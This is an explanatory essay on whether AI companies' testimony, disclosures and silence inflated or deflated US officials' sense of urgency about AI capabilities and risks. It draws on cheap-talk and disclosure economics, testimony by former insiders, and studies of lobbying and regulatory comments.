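# Did AI companies' information inflate or deflate officials' sense of urgency about AI?

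## The dispute over company information and official urgency

Governments learn much of what they know about the most advanced general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models from the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These developers testify before legislatures, brief officials, publish test results and forecast what their next systems will do. Since 2023, some critics have said that executives exaggerated how soon very powerful AI would arrive so they could gain investment, public money and influence. Others have said that the companies played down the dangers of their products to escape regulation. The dispute is about whether what developers told officials, mostly in Washington, or withheld from them left those officials with more or less urgency about AI than the evidence warranted.

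### Why officials depend on developers

A developer's staff work with a new model before anyone outside the company can use it. They know what data it was trained on, which safety problems arose during development and how it scored on internal tests. Much of this never becomes public, as Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Outsiders cannot easily check a company's information by rebuilding a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time), because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The leading companies also have in-house systems more capable than any available to the public.

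Officials know least about the models that a company uses only internally. When a model is released publicly, users, academics, journalists and rivals produce evidence about it, even if the company would rather they didn't. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that regulators have no such evidence about internal models, so they cannot find out for themselves which systems exist or what they can do. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, whose makers must file trial protocols before testing begins. Two state laws from late 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, narrow the gap a little by requiring developers to submit confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but neither state gets an independent way to verify them. The laws also don't specify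 the information officials most need. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list that includes how much more capable internal models are than public ones, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

Officials do not depend entirely on companies for information about AI. Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model before releasing it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, has agreements to test models from Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind before release, though a page from the advocacy group Encode describes these agreements as voluntary. Governments also have information about foreign adversaries that no company has. Still, a developer that discloses voluntarily can choose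 what to disclose, and both groups of critics base their arguments on this.

### The case that developers exaggerate

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, argues that companies hype artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do almost any mental task a person can do. It says firms keep announcing that AGI is close because their way of building AI needs ever more chips and data, and only the expectation of an enormous payoff keeps the money coming. In its account, governments that believe the promise then support American firms in a race to AGI and have an excuse to leave today's products alone. It argues that warnings of catastrophe also help the firms, because they imply that the technology is powerful and that the United States must keep it out of Chinese hands. The institute cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration,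 anxious about Japan, put a billion dollars into a Strategic Computing Initiative that failed even by its own standards. It adds that talk of AGI and its dangers draws attention from harms already happening, a claim that researchers have examined in survey experiments.

None of this commits the AI Now Institute to the view that AI is safe. In the institute's *The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot* (November 2026), its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, still separated real safety concerns from what she regards as unsubstantiated claims about extinction.

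Contributors to the online magazine Tech Policy Press address officials more directly. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) cites a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Policymakers were behaving as if the opposite were settled. But the survey doesn't fully support the essay's title, because it asked about only one route to AGI, and someone who thinks that scaling alone will fail may still expect a new method to succeed soon. Salvaggio's criticism of vague definitions is stronger. In a single interview, a former Biden adviser and a journalist shifted between half a dozen definitions of AGI, and nobody can check a forecast of something so loosely defined.

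*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) links the promise of AGI to Stargate, the data-centre venture that President Trump announced alongside company chiefs in January 2025, and to a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives passed that year. It asserts both links without evidence from inside the decision-making.

A developer can exaggerate a model's ability without saying anything false. It may report an exam score accurately and call it "human-level performance", and an official may then assume the model can do ordinary work as well as a graduate. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Validating Claims About AI* that governments already base decisions on questionable readings like this.

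### The case that developers understate

Safety advocates and former employees say the companies downplay AI's risks, and they point first to what the companies keep private. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) reproduces it in full. The signers wrote that developers hold substantial private information about their systems' capabilities and risks, have only weak obligations to share it with governments, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They also wrote that confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking out, and that ordinary whistleblower law helped little because it covers illegal acts and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

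OpenAI said publicly that it took security seriously. But in testimony to senators that September, Saunders, who had spent three years on the company's technical staff, said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said that the company had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in its testing.

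Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the same hearing that people in policy circles often saw AGI as science fiction or a marketing ploy, while many scientists inside the companies expected it within 10 or 20 years and some within one to three. Many of these scientists also thought it could be extremely dangerous (Toner, 2024, *Written testimony of Helen Toner*). Companies meanwhile told lawmakers that the science was too young for regulation, but continued developing the technology. If Toner is right, officials heard a milder account than people inside the companies gave each other.

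The two camps therefore disagree about the technology as well as about motives. Saunders told the senators that AGI might be as little as three years away. The AI Now Institute regards that claim as hype, whoever makes it. Evidence that the speakers are sincere only partly settles this disagreement. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, insisted that it was no "marketing stunt". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. That makes a simple commercial motive less likely. But sincere people can be wrong, and Salvaggio writes that those who go to work on AGI "pass through a filter that sorts believers from unbelievers", which is a reason to expect their views to lean in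 one direction.

### Capability urgency and risk urgency

Distinguishing two kinds of urgency resolves part of the dispute, because an official can have either without the other. Capability urgency is the belief that powerful AI is coming soon and that government must act to gain or keep its benefits. Risk urgency is the belief that AI may soon cause serious harm and that government must act to prevent it.

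| | Low risk urgency | High risk urgency |
|---|---|---|
| High capability urgency | Vice President JD Vance at the Paris AI summit, February 2025 | Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi's proposed AGI Safety Act |
| Low capability urgency | White House adviser Sriram Krishnan on imminent AGI, 2025 | The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, September 2026 |

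Vance said in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (Roll Call, 2025). In July he warned that America could not rest on its lead (Fortune, 2025). Krishnamoorthi told a hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that he wanted no AGI, American or Chinese, on the market until someone had shown it to be safe. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described the hearing as a sign that lawmakers had begun to take AGI seriously. Placing him in the upper row is a judgement based on the hearing and on a bill that treats AGI as near enough to legislate for.

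Sanders and Casar clearly believe that very powerful AI may come soon. They are in the lower row because they want government to stop it, whereas capability urgency means wanting government to move quickly to secure its benefits. Common Dreams reported that Casar called the situation "an emergency".

Krishnan was the hardest official to classify because he dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that events had disproved, yet helped write the administration's plan for winning the AI race. His colleague David Sacks held both attitudes too. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quoted an August 2025 post in which he said that "Doomer narratives were wrong" and welcomed the competition that would help America win. An official may stop expecting AGI soon but still feel urgency about leading in AI.

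A developer can raise capability urgency and lower risk urgency with the same message. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for a federal agency to license and audit powerful models. Fortune (2025) contrasted that request with his testimony in May 2025, when he said that continued American leadership required "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Axios (2025) reported that he and three other executives asked for minimal regulation and maximum government support against China. The safety commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that Altman now behaved as if AI had no major downside, not even unemployment. A critic of AI hype could object that the same testimony promoted a race with China. If both are right about its effect, senators came away with too much capability urgency and too little risk urgency.

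### Inflation, deflation and the independent baseline

An official's urgency is inflated if what developers said made it higher than the independent baseline, and deflated if what they said or withheld made it lower. The independent baseline is how urgent an informed observer with the same evidence and no stake in the outcome would have judged AI to be at the time. If a developer withheld something, the observer's evidence must include it. Otherwise the observer would know no more than the official, and secrecy could never count as deflation.

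Nobody can measure this baseline directly. Toner told the Senate that no high-quality, neutral method existed for deciding between experts' forecasts, so the baseline at any date is a range, often a wide one. Surveys of researchers give a rough indication of it, as does the *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 experts contributed. Governments nominated the report's advisers, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over its content. Those experts cannot see most of the companies' internal results either, so the report is a better check on exaggeration than on concealment.

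Whether a forecast comes true does not settle whether company information inflated an official's sense of urgency. Suppose that in March 2025, after a developer's briefing, an official put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 80 percent, while disinterested experts with the same papers would have said 30. If AGI then arrived in 2027, the official would look prescient, but the briefing would still have inflated his or her confidence. Likewise, a missed forecast does not necessarily mean that the earlier urgency was excessive. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by forecasters outside the developers, had AGI arriving in 2027 until one of its creators pushed the date back. Krishnan complained that he had been misled. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus argues that the date slipped and that the scenario's faults should have been clear when it came out. Only the second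 point bears on whether officials were wrong to take the scenario seriously at the time. Since no developer wrote it, any excess urgency it produced falls outside inflation as defined here.

The same caution applies to officials who were calm. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that members of the administration commonly thought fears about AI were overstated in early 2025, and that Anthropic's new frontier model, Mythos, made them reconsider in 2026. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The change of mind does not show that the earlier calm was unreasonable given the evidence in early 2025.

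Company statements may not have caused officials' actions, because the officials may have made up their minds first. Vance gave his Paris speech three months before Altman's second Senate appearance, so Altman may have been fitting his message to an administration that had already settled its position. Both may also have been reacting to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose model had startled Washington that winter. Sacks defended his optimism by pointing to something outsiders could observe, that rival models kept overtaking one another and none pulled far ahead. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the argument.

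Officials also hear from several sources at once. According to a page from the Office of Rep. Min, Representative Eli Crane asked at a 2026 House roundtable whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Industry leaders attended, as did Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Officials also discount what they hear. Vance, for example, suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. Formal models of biased advice start from this kind of suspicion. Better evidence of influence would be an official's own account of what changed their mind, or a comparison with similar officials who never got the briefing.

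### Chronology, May 2023 to December 2026

- May 2023: Sam Altman asks the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI models. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI safety.
- 4 June 2024: Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish the "Right to Warn" letter.
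- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- 11 February 2025: Vice President Vance speaks at the AI summit in Paris.
- 8 May 2025: Altman and three other technology executives testify to the Senate Commerce Committee.
- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- 29 September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom of California signs SB 53.
- Spring 2026: The White House asks Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, as Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* relates.
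- June 2026: President Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI.
- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic. Senator Sanders cites the warning the next day and says that he will introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).
- Early December 2026: Congress has passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI.

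## What theory predicts when companies inform the government

Officials usually know that a developer has a financial interest in what they believe. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much a listener can learn from such a source, and whether the source can shift the listener's beliefs in its favor. The answers depend mostly on what the listener knows about the source.

### Advice from a biased expert

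Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an expert who knows a fact and a decision-maker who has to act on it. The expert can send any message without penalty and nobody can check it, so economists call it cheap talk. The two want similar but not identical outcomes, and both know how much their preferences differ.

Suppose AI's true urgency is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The developer knows the number. The official wants a response that matches it, and the loss from a wrong response is the square of the error. The developer wants the response to be 0.1 higher than the true number, perhaps because a government spends more when it is in a hurry.

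Exact reports can't stay credible in this setting. If the official took them at face value, a developer that saw 0.4 would report 0.5. An official who knew this would subtract 0.1, so the developer would report 0.6 to get the response it wanted, and the figures would soon mean nothing. Rough statements can still be credible because they force the developer to choose between a response that is much too high and one that is too low.

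Suppose the developer reports "low" when the truth is below some cutoff, c, and "high" when it is above. The official's best guess is then the middle of the reported range, which is c/2 after "low" and (1 + c)/2 after "high". A developer that sees exactly c must be indifferent between the two messages, so the response it wants, c + 0.1, must lie halfway between those guesses. That gives c + 0.1 = (1 + 2c)/4, so c = 0.3. The official therefore guesses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high".

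*Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) restates the rule that at most N messages can work when the bias is at least 1/(2N(N+1)) but below 1/(2N(N−1)). A bias of 0.1 lies between 1/12 and 1/4, so no more than two messages can work. A bias of 0.05 would allow three, and at 0.25 or more the official learns nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected part of the original proof, but the theorem still holds.

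The official hears "low" 30 percent of the time and "high" 70 percent of the time, so the average belief is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.5, the same as before the developer spoke. But the official's estimates are less precise than they would be with honest advice. Their expected squared error is about 0.031, compared with zero with honest advice and 0.083 with no advice. The developer's expected loss is also higher, at 0.041 instead of the 0.01 it would be if the official could trust it completely. This gives a company some reason to welcome outside testing.

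The same result holds for a developer that wants officials to worry less about risk. If it wants a response 0.1 lower than the official would choose, the cut moves to 0.7 and the official's belief is either 0.35 or 0.85, which is again 0.5 on average.

That average covers all the values the truth might have taken, so the official can still be far off on any one occasion. If the truth is 0.31, the official hears "high" and believes 0.65. An independent observer with the developer's evidence would have said 0.31, so the official's urgency is inflated despite perfect reasoning. If the truth is 0.95, the same message leaves the official's urgency too low. One official's overreaction is therefore weak evidence of gullibility, and a string of errors in the same direction is much better evidence.

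Exaggerated reports can inflate officials' sense of urgency for long only if officials fail to discount them. If an official believes every report and the developer always adds 0.1, capped at the top of the scale, the average belief rises to about 0.6. Discounting correctly is harder in practice than in the model, because the official has to know the size and direction of the bias. An official who overestimates the exaggeration will end up too calm. With AI risk, even the direction is unsettled, because critics disagree about whether companies gain more by frightening officials or by calming them.

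Chung and Harbaugh tested how people respond to advice from experts whose incentives may bias it. Decision-makers partly discounted the advice, and most subjects were somewhat reluctant to lie. Disclosing the experts' incentives could improve communication but did not guarantee unbiased advice. The partial discount may have been large enough, since advice from a somewhat honest expert should be only partly discounted.

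Crawford and Sobel's model predicts that a biased expert will be vague when the listener understands the bias, so vague company statements can't by themselves show that officials were misled. A post titled *anthropic did not call for a pause on ai* accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of mentioning many possible risks and benefits without committing to specifics, so as to please opposing audiences. That may well be their motive, but the bias the model describes could also explain the vagueness.

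### When silence counts as bad news

Outsiders can often check a company's published test results, unlike its forecasts. When they can, the developer can withhold evidence but not invent it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that buyers in this position expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Economists call this process unraveling. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, trace the argument to Milgrom and to work by Grossman and Hart a year earlier.

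Suppose a safety test gives a danger score from 0 to 1, with all scores equally likely, and every developer wants the official to believe its score is low. If nobody published, the official would assume 0.5, so any developer with a lower score would gain by publishing. The official would then infer that the silent developers scored between 0.5 and 1, or 0.75 on average, so those with scores below 0.75 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with a score of 1 has no reason to publish. A company therefore gains nothing by hiding its results, because the official assumes its score is 1.

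This works only if the official is sure that the developer has a score. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not change their firm's earnings. In the version of his answer that Kartik and colleagues use, the listener doesn't know whether the sender has any information, and a sender with none can't prove it. So a developer that says nothing about a dangerous capability may be hiding a bad result or may never have run the test.

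If the chance that it ran the test is 50 percent, the official's belief after silence is a weighted average of 0.5, for developers that never tested, and the average score of those that are hiding one. Developers publish scores below some cut, s, and hide those above it. At the cut a developer must be indifferent, so the official must read silence as exactly s:

s = [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − s) × (1 + s)/2] ÷ [0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − s)]

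The solution is s = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Developers with worse scores stay quiet. Their scores average 0.79, but the official believes 0.59, so withholding deflates the official's urgency in the most worrying cases. The official again makes no mistake, because in 71 percent of silences the developer has no result to hide. Those developers look somewhat more dangerous than they should, and the average belief across all cases is again 0.5.

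The deflation shrinks as the official becomes surer that a test took place. If the official thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it did, they read silence as 0.76. A rule that made developers list the tests they had run, even without the scores, would therefore produce much of the disclosure that the unraveling argument predicts. The deflation is largest for models that companies use only internally, since officials may not know that these models exist.

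Real listeners seem more trusting than either model assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a disclosure game in which senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Officials who deal with frontier AI seldom get such feedback, since a hidden result may stay hidden for years.

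In practice, silence about AI risk is so common that it may carry little information. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's largest companies, found that most acknowledge no AI risks in public. Outsiders can't tell whether a quiet company manages its risks well or not at all, and companies that do speak up get little credit and may attract criticism. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) expects voluntary information-sharing between AI labs and the US government to fall short as transparency becomes more expensive.

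### Rival companies as a check

Officials rarely hear from only one company. If two rivals held the same evidence and wanted opposite things, one of them would always gain by revealing it. But rival developers can't see each other's internal tests. Kartik and colleagues modeled senders who each hold separate evidence, and found that adding a second sender can help or harm the receiver, depending on the cost of disclosure.

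When publishing and hiding information both cost nothing, adding a second source doesn't change what the first one reveals. When publishing is costly, for instance because of legal review or trade secrets, adding a second source makes the first reveal less. A source that is undecided about publishing knows that if it stays silent, the official will assume its evidence is less favorable than it is. It also expects the rival's evidence to correct some of that error, so it has less reason to pay for disclosure. The official can end up worse off than with a single source, even if the two sources want opposite things.

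The effect reverses when hiding information is costly. The official then views a silent sender too favourably, and the rival's evidence is likely to make that view less favourable. Penalties can create such a cost. In January 2015, for example, the US road-safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Hearing from sources with opposing interests should therefore help officials most where the law punishes concealment. On some questions developers' interests hardly conflict, since any company raising money gains if people expect large advances soon.

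### Warnings that cost something

A developer can make a warning more believable to officials by sending a costly signal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that would bring the sender a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backed down. Its brief applies the idea to AI and covers "tying hands", where the sender makes a public commitment that would hurt it to break, and "sunk costs", where the sender takes the loss from the start. A developer ties its hands when it backs a law that binds it. It incurs a sunk cost when it delays a product, because it gives up the revenue whatever happens later.

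Suppose a delay costs $100 million. A developer that has found a real danger expects the delay to save it $300 million in accidents and lawsuits, so it waits. A developer that has found nothing would gain only $50 million in goodwill, so it releases the product. An official who sees a delay can infer that the danger is real. Now suppose both developers are preparing to go public, and investors would pay $80 million more for a company whose model seems too powerful to release. The developer that has found nothing would now gain $130 million from waiting, so it waits too, and the official can no longer infer anything about the danger from a delay.

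So a company's sacrifice is evidence that it believes its warning only if the sacrifice exceeds what a company that didn't believe the warning would have gained by giving it, and outsiders can rarely measure both. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026, Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". In June, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* pointed out that both companies were filing for stock listings while they called for caution. Both points weaken the inference from a company's sacrifice to its sincerity, though neither shows that the warnings were false.

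Support for regulation has a similar weakness. A developer that already runs expensive tests loses little from a law that requires them, while its smaller competitors may lose much more. The commitment also may not last, for reasons that *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes for governments but that also apply to companies. Leaders and their aims change, so a sincere promise today may be a poor guide to later conduct. A penalty that looks large now may also look trivial compared with the gains from a much more powerful AI.

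Competition can suppress honest warnings too. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that holds verified evidence of a dangerous capability. Publishing the evidence helps defenders protect themselves, but a competitor may infer from it that the lab has made progress, and speed up. A lab with a valuable lead has more to lose from this, so it stays silent more often.

To illustrate Ding's model, suppose a warning is worth 4 to any lab, a rival's acceleration does 6 units of harm to an advanced lab and 2 to a less advanced one, and the effort of preparing a warning is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20. If the rival speeds up after half of all warnings, an advanced lab would warn only when the effort is below 1, or 5 percent of the time, while a less advanced lab would warn 15 percent of the time. Officials would hear least from the labs with the most to report,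 which would deflate their sense of urgency even if no lab wanted to avoid regulation.

Ding also finds that if a lab's only gain from warning is a lower chance of a shared accident, it will accept the downsides of warning only when the warning reduces that chance overall. This may not hold if outsiders also reward the lab for warning. Subsidies lead to more warnings but also make rivals speed up more often. Adding a confidential channel alongside the public one can make each public warning less likely to speed rivals up.

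Officials' ability to check a company's warning may add more to its credibility than any sacrifice the company makes. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two labs that may suspect each other of exaggerating a danger to gain an advantage. This suspicion can prevent joint action even when the evidence is strong, and disclosing information selectively to make a warning sound graver can undermine trust in it. In the model, a warning is most credible when the lab receiving it is close to verifying it independently. If that also holds for officials, a capable government testing body makes company warnings more believable even before it has tested the AI model concerned.

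### What each criticism predicts

Critics who claim inflation mostly mean urgency about AI's capabilities, and those who claim deflation mostly mean urgency about its risks. The table uses the terms the same way, so the evidence could support both claims. The last column describes officials who adjusted roughly correctly for the companies' interests.

| Evidence | Developers inflated capability urgency | Developers deflated risk urgency | Officials discounted correctly |
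|---|---|---|---|
| Company claims compared with later results | Forecasts usually prove too strong, and officials had accepted them | Harms appear that companies had played down, and officials were unprepared | Company claims may lean one way, but officials' own estimates do not |
| Internal company records | Staff expect slower progress than executives describe to officials | Staff know of dangers that officials never heard about | Officials had already assumed roughly what the records show |
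| Similar officials with and without company briefings | Briefed officials expect powerful AI sooner | Briefed officials worry less about harm | Briefings move officials up in some cases and down in others |
| Timing of disclosures | Impressive results come out quickly, disappointing ones slowly or never | Troubling results come out late, or through leaks and former staff | Officials treat a missing result as a warning sign and ask for it |
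| Lobbying | Companies cite imminent breakthroughs when they ask for money, chips or lighter rules | Companies oppose duties to test and report, and call the dangers speculative | Officials seek other evidence before they grant such requests |
| Costly acts by companies | Dramatic warnings cost little or bring in investment | Companies avoid delays and binding rules that would confirm a danger | Officials give weight only to acts that an insincere company would not find worthwhile |

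## Studies of industry influence on what officials read and hear

To test these predictions, researchers need to know what companies tell officials, and most of that is private. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed people who follow AI policy closely. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues counted the sources that companies and others cite in comments to federal agencies. The interviewees thought industry had a great deal of influence over what officials know, but the comments show little sign of it, probably mostly because the two teams looked in different places.

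### What policy experts described

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, academics and other researchers, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, a few of them in Europe. They did not approach anyone who worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most for AI.

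Experts named agenda-setting (influence over which problems and solutions officials consider) as an important channel in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and information management, the selective release or withholding of facts, in 9. These counts don't measure how much any channel changed officials' minds, and showing the experts a list may have prompted some of their answers.

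Interviewees said that companies regularly told policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States could win an arms race with China. Companies also ran workshops on which AI harms deserved attention, and they published voluntary safety policies that officials might then treat as the starting point for law. An AI ethics researcher complained that interest in generated text and images left police and military uses of AI unexamined. According to a former congressional staffer, companies like to argue over technical details because they have far more data than officials do.

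As an example of information management, one interviewee pointed out that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, while other developers were still releasing such details. Other interviewees mentioned secrecy about training data, slow answers to official questions, and hand-picked stories of responsible use that made new rules look unnecessary.

If officials believed the China argument, it would raise their capability urgency. Most of the other examples would lower risk urgency or direct it at a different risk. One expert described industry figures who said that the people who build AI aren't afraid of it, which is the opposite of what Toner told senators about scientists inside the companies. None of the examples involves an executive exaggerating how soon AGI will arrive. This is only weak evidence against the charge of hype, because the interview questions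 were about influence over regulation and gave interviewees no particular reason to mention forecasts.

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, and two of them doubted that this applied to AI. One of the two, an economist, said that talk of regulatory barriers made little sense when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence it had.

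These views are from early 2024, so they don't cover the Trump administration that took office a year later. Wei and colleagues also set out to study only harmful influence, so their study doesn't show how often companies made officials better informed. The former staffer remembered a hearing where experts hired by a cryptocurrency exchange gave Congress real help but also made points that suited the exchange. Officials probably get a similar mixture from AI developers, and the interviews don't show how well officials can tell the two apart.

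### Too much information, or too little

Wei and colleagues group agenda-setting, information management and a third channel, information overload, under the term "information capture". Wagner (2010) had used the term mainly for overload in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, which examined pollution rules at the Environmental Protection Agency.

A US agency that proposes a rule must by law consider every comment it receives, and nothing limits how long or technical a comment can be. A company with enough lawyers and engineers can therefore send the agency large amounts of detail, follow up with letters, calls and meetings, and threaten to sue over its objections. Public-interest groups don't have the resources to read it all, and their donors lose interest in disputes that are too complicated to explain, so the groups drop out. The agency then hears mostly from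 one side, even if the company hasn't persuaded anyone. Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, and even when no company planned it.

The usual complaint is that officials get too little information about frontier AI. Only one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees raised overload, citing the many industry comments on a federal framework for managing AI risk. Wagner treats secrecy as a problem related to overload because it makes facts hard or impossible for others to obtain, so her account partly covers an unpublished safety test. But a page limit, which would help with too many comments, would not reveal that test's result.

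### What businesses put in writing

Tran and colleagues looked for information capture in public comments. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, for AI terms and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. A docket is the file on a proposed rule or request for information, including the public comments on it. The dockets held 13,698 comments. The team dropped comments under two pages, near-identical letters from mass campaigns and files without readable text, which left 2,664. One of their statistical models covers all 2,664 comments but lists only 26 dockets, and they don't explain the difference.

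A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted the sentences that cited sources, along with the sources themselves. In 101 comments that the researchers had marked up by hand as a check, the model found about 90 percent of the citing sentences, and about 82 percent of the sentences it returned were correct. Simple rules sorted most sources into research articles, legal citations, government documents and websites. Claude Opus 5 searched the web for the rest. The researchers checked 623 of its confident answers, and 620 were right.

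A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Comments of the same length from universities cited 2.4 times as many, from civil society groups 2.3 times, from government bodies just over twice and from trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses did not stand out for citing themselves. Of the 38 organisations that made 55 percent of all self-citations, only ten were businesses.

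Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Their figures are evidence against one version of this idea, in which companies overwhelm agencies with studies, but weaker evidence against Wagner's version. Wagner was worried about volume, and the team removed volume from the comparison by comparing comments at equal length. They also left out every attachment after the first. A long, technical comment with few references would fit Wagner's description well but score low on their measure of evidence.

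The figures also aren't specific to AI developers, because the business category covers every kind of company that commented. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate, and Tran and colleagues suggest that companies leave legal citations to them. The main limitation is that a developer's most important evidence may be unpublished. If a company describes an internal test in a comment, the agency has to take its word for it, and the study records a claim without a source.

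It is also unclear how much comments matter. Many of the dockets have not led to a rule, so Tran and colleagues could not test whether the evidence changed anything. They cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text.

### What it would take to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that anyone alleging capture should state what the public interest requires, specifically enough that evidence could prove the statement wrong. They should also show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. People often infer capture only from the fact that an industry got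 what it wanted, which falls well short of this standard.

Their best example of weaker evidence is a letter from 1892. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, since the railways could make good use of the commission. The letter records only what one man with a stake in the matter expected, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence that the railways did use the commission this way. Similarly, a leaked email in which an AI executive hoped to frighten or calm senators would show what the executive intended, but not whether the executive influenced any senator.

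*Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), a chapter in the same book, adds that generations of research have found agency decisions that matched an industry's wishes, but that few of these studies could rule out other explanations, such as the industry and the public wanting the same thing. Any comparison of what AI companies requested with the policies they got has the same problem.

Neither study of AI policy meets the standard, and neither team claims that it does. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that industry has captured US policy. Their interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, which suggests how hard the first condition is to satisfy.

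Whether AI companies inflated or deflated officials' sense of urgency is a separate question from whether they captured those officials. An executive who sincerely expects AGI within two years can make an official feel too much urgency, even if no policy follows. A legislator can also understand the risks and still vote with a donor. Proving or failing to prove capture therefore would not settle whether company information distorted officials' beliefs.

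### Lobbyists, and the contacts nobody counts

Lobbying registers give a rough idea of how many people are paid to talk to officials about AI. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles.

| Year | Lobbyists reporting work on AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists |
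|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

Corporations and their trade groups did 82 percent of the hiring in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce hired 91 of these lobbyists, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55.

Most of the 3,570 lobbyists don't work for frontier developers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the 31 largest clients that Tanglis and O'Grady list, while Netflix and the medical device maker Medtronic each hired 30 lobbyists. These lobbyists report AI as one subject among several, and probably few of them brief officials on when AGI will arrive. The figures are better evidence that AI has become a concern of American business in general than that developers have given officials in Washington a large number of forecasts.

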